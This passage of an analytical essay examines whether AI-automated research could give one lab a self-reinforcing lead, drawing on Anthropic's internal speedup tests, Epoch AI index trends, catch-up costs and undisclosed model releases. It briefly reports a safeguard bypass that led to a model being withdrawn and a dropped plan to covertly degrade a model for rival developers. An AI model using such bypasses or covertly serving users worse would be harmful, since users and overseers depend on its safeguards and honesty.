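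If staff worked four times as fast, but only on the quarter of research that does not wait for experiments, research as a whole would run about 1.23 times as fast. Staff could therefore honestly report a fourfold speedup while their lab's models improved only a little sooner. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

Anthropic's controlled tests are more informative than the survey. In one, Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 per cent of the possible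 improvement, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The second figure is the better guide to whether Claude could replace a good researcher, and it suggests that in the spring of 2026 Claude could not.

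OpenAI expects to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic has said it could automate its research and development as soon as early 2027. Specialists at both companies and at Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months unless governments stepped in, iXBT reports. These specialists know things outsiders do not, but their employers use such forecasts to raise money.

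### Outside measurements

The best scores on Epoch AI's index have not pulled away from their old trend, as they should have if automated research were already speeding up the public frontier. A straight line through the record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 gives a score of 165.3 for early September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Epoch AI had recalculated its scores in the meantime, which raised at least one older model by about a point, so Astra was no more than level with the trend.

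Epoch AI found that the best score by an AI model began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, about when labs turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until early 2025, so AI-written code cannot have caused that acceleration.

Automation may have contributed to progress even if the index rises in a straight line. Each further gain may be harder to find, so progress might have slowed without automation. Compute has also been growing very fast, and the index cannot separate its effect from that of AI researchers. When the index was new, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady gains in points still mean that the length of tasks models can finish is growing exponentially.

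Models look less capable in tests of whole jobs than on benchmarks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them ranked first and second on its index. Other researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, and the papers' authors rejected both of its attempts. These samples are small, but the results agree with Anthropic's finding that AI is weakest at choosing and judging research.

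### Why rivals may keep catching up

Every lead since GPT-4 has ended because a rival could learn from the leading model. A developer that releases a model shows everyone that its capabilities are achievable, and often reveals a good deal about how to achieve them. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models have been about four months behind in 2026.

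Catching up also costs less than leading. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given score falls quickly. A follower can therefore match last year's best model for a fraction of the price. Leaders also catch up with each other this way. In the September tests, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at $3.26 a task, compared with $7.63 for Fable, according to TRT Haber.

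Chip suppliers have an interest in keeping several labs in business. Nvidia sells to nearly all of them, and Google and SpaceXAI both rent chips to competitors. To make a lead of a few months permanent, a lab would have to outbid its rivals for chips, and companies that sell chips to everyone would rather not depend on one customer.

These arguments hold for the past, but two of them weaken if AI does most of the research. First, imitation works because labs sell their best models, and a leader may stop doing so. Anthropic planned a milder step, secretly making Claude Fable 5 less useful to people who were using it to develop competing AI, but dropped the plan, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Second, a lab that could turn chips into research without needing more people could afford to pay more for each chip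 than a rival. Suppliers prefer to have several customers, but they might give that up for one customer's very high offer.

The third argument is stronger. Unless a leader discovers something nobody else can, its rivals should reach the same self-improving stage some months later and speed up too, as in the example above, where the calendar gap stayed at three months. The length of the gap doesn't settle how much damage a leader could do, or how much money it could make, in that time.

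### Leads that the public cannot see

The table of past leads dates each one from a public release, which can be months after the lab's own staff began using the model. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, and selected partners got it in April. OpenAI led the public index until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so Anthropic may have had the better model for at least two months of the lead that the table credits to OpenAI.

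The size of the error depends on how long each lab waits:

true lead = public lead + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose one lab's released models appear to be a month ahead of a rival's. If the lab holds its models for three months before release and the rival holds its own for one, the lab is really three months ahead. If the delays are reversed, it is a month behind. At 14 points of progress a year, a two-month difference in delays equals about 2.3 points, more than GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1.

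Access can also end after a release. Soon after launching Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from all users because the US government objected to a method of bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic kept first place on the public index, but for a time nobody outside the company could use its best public model.

METR's examination of Anthropic's unreleased models remains the best outside look at these hidden gaps, but it covered only one lab. Sergey Brin said in October that Google would be a couple of models ahead of Argon by the time the public heard his remark. That was true of Google's releases within weeks, but it doesn't show how Google compared with Anthropic or OpenAI.

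Automated research gives a lab more reason to delay releasing a model. Keeping a model in-house used to mean giving up sales for little benefit. If the model speeds up research, each month of exclusive use brings the next model closer, and Anthropic already favours research over sales when it divides its compute. A self-reinforcing lead could therefore begin while the labs were still a point or two apart in public rankings.
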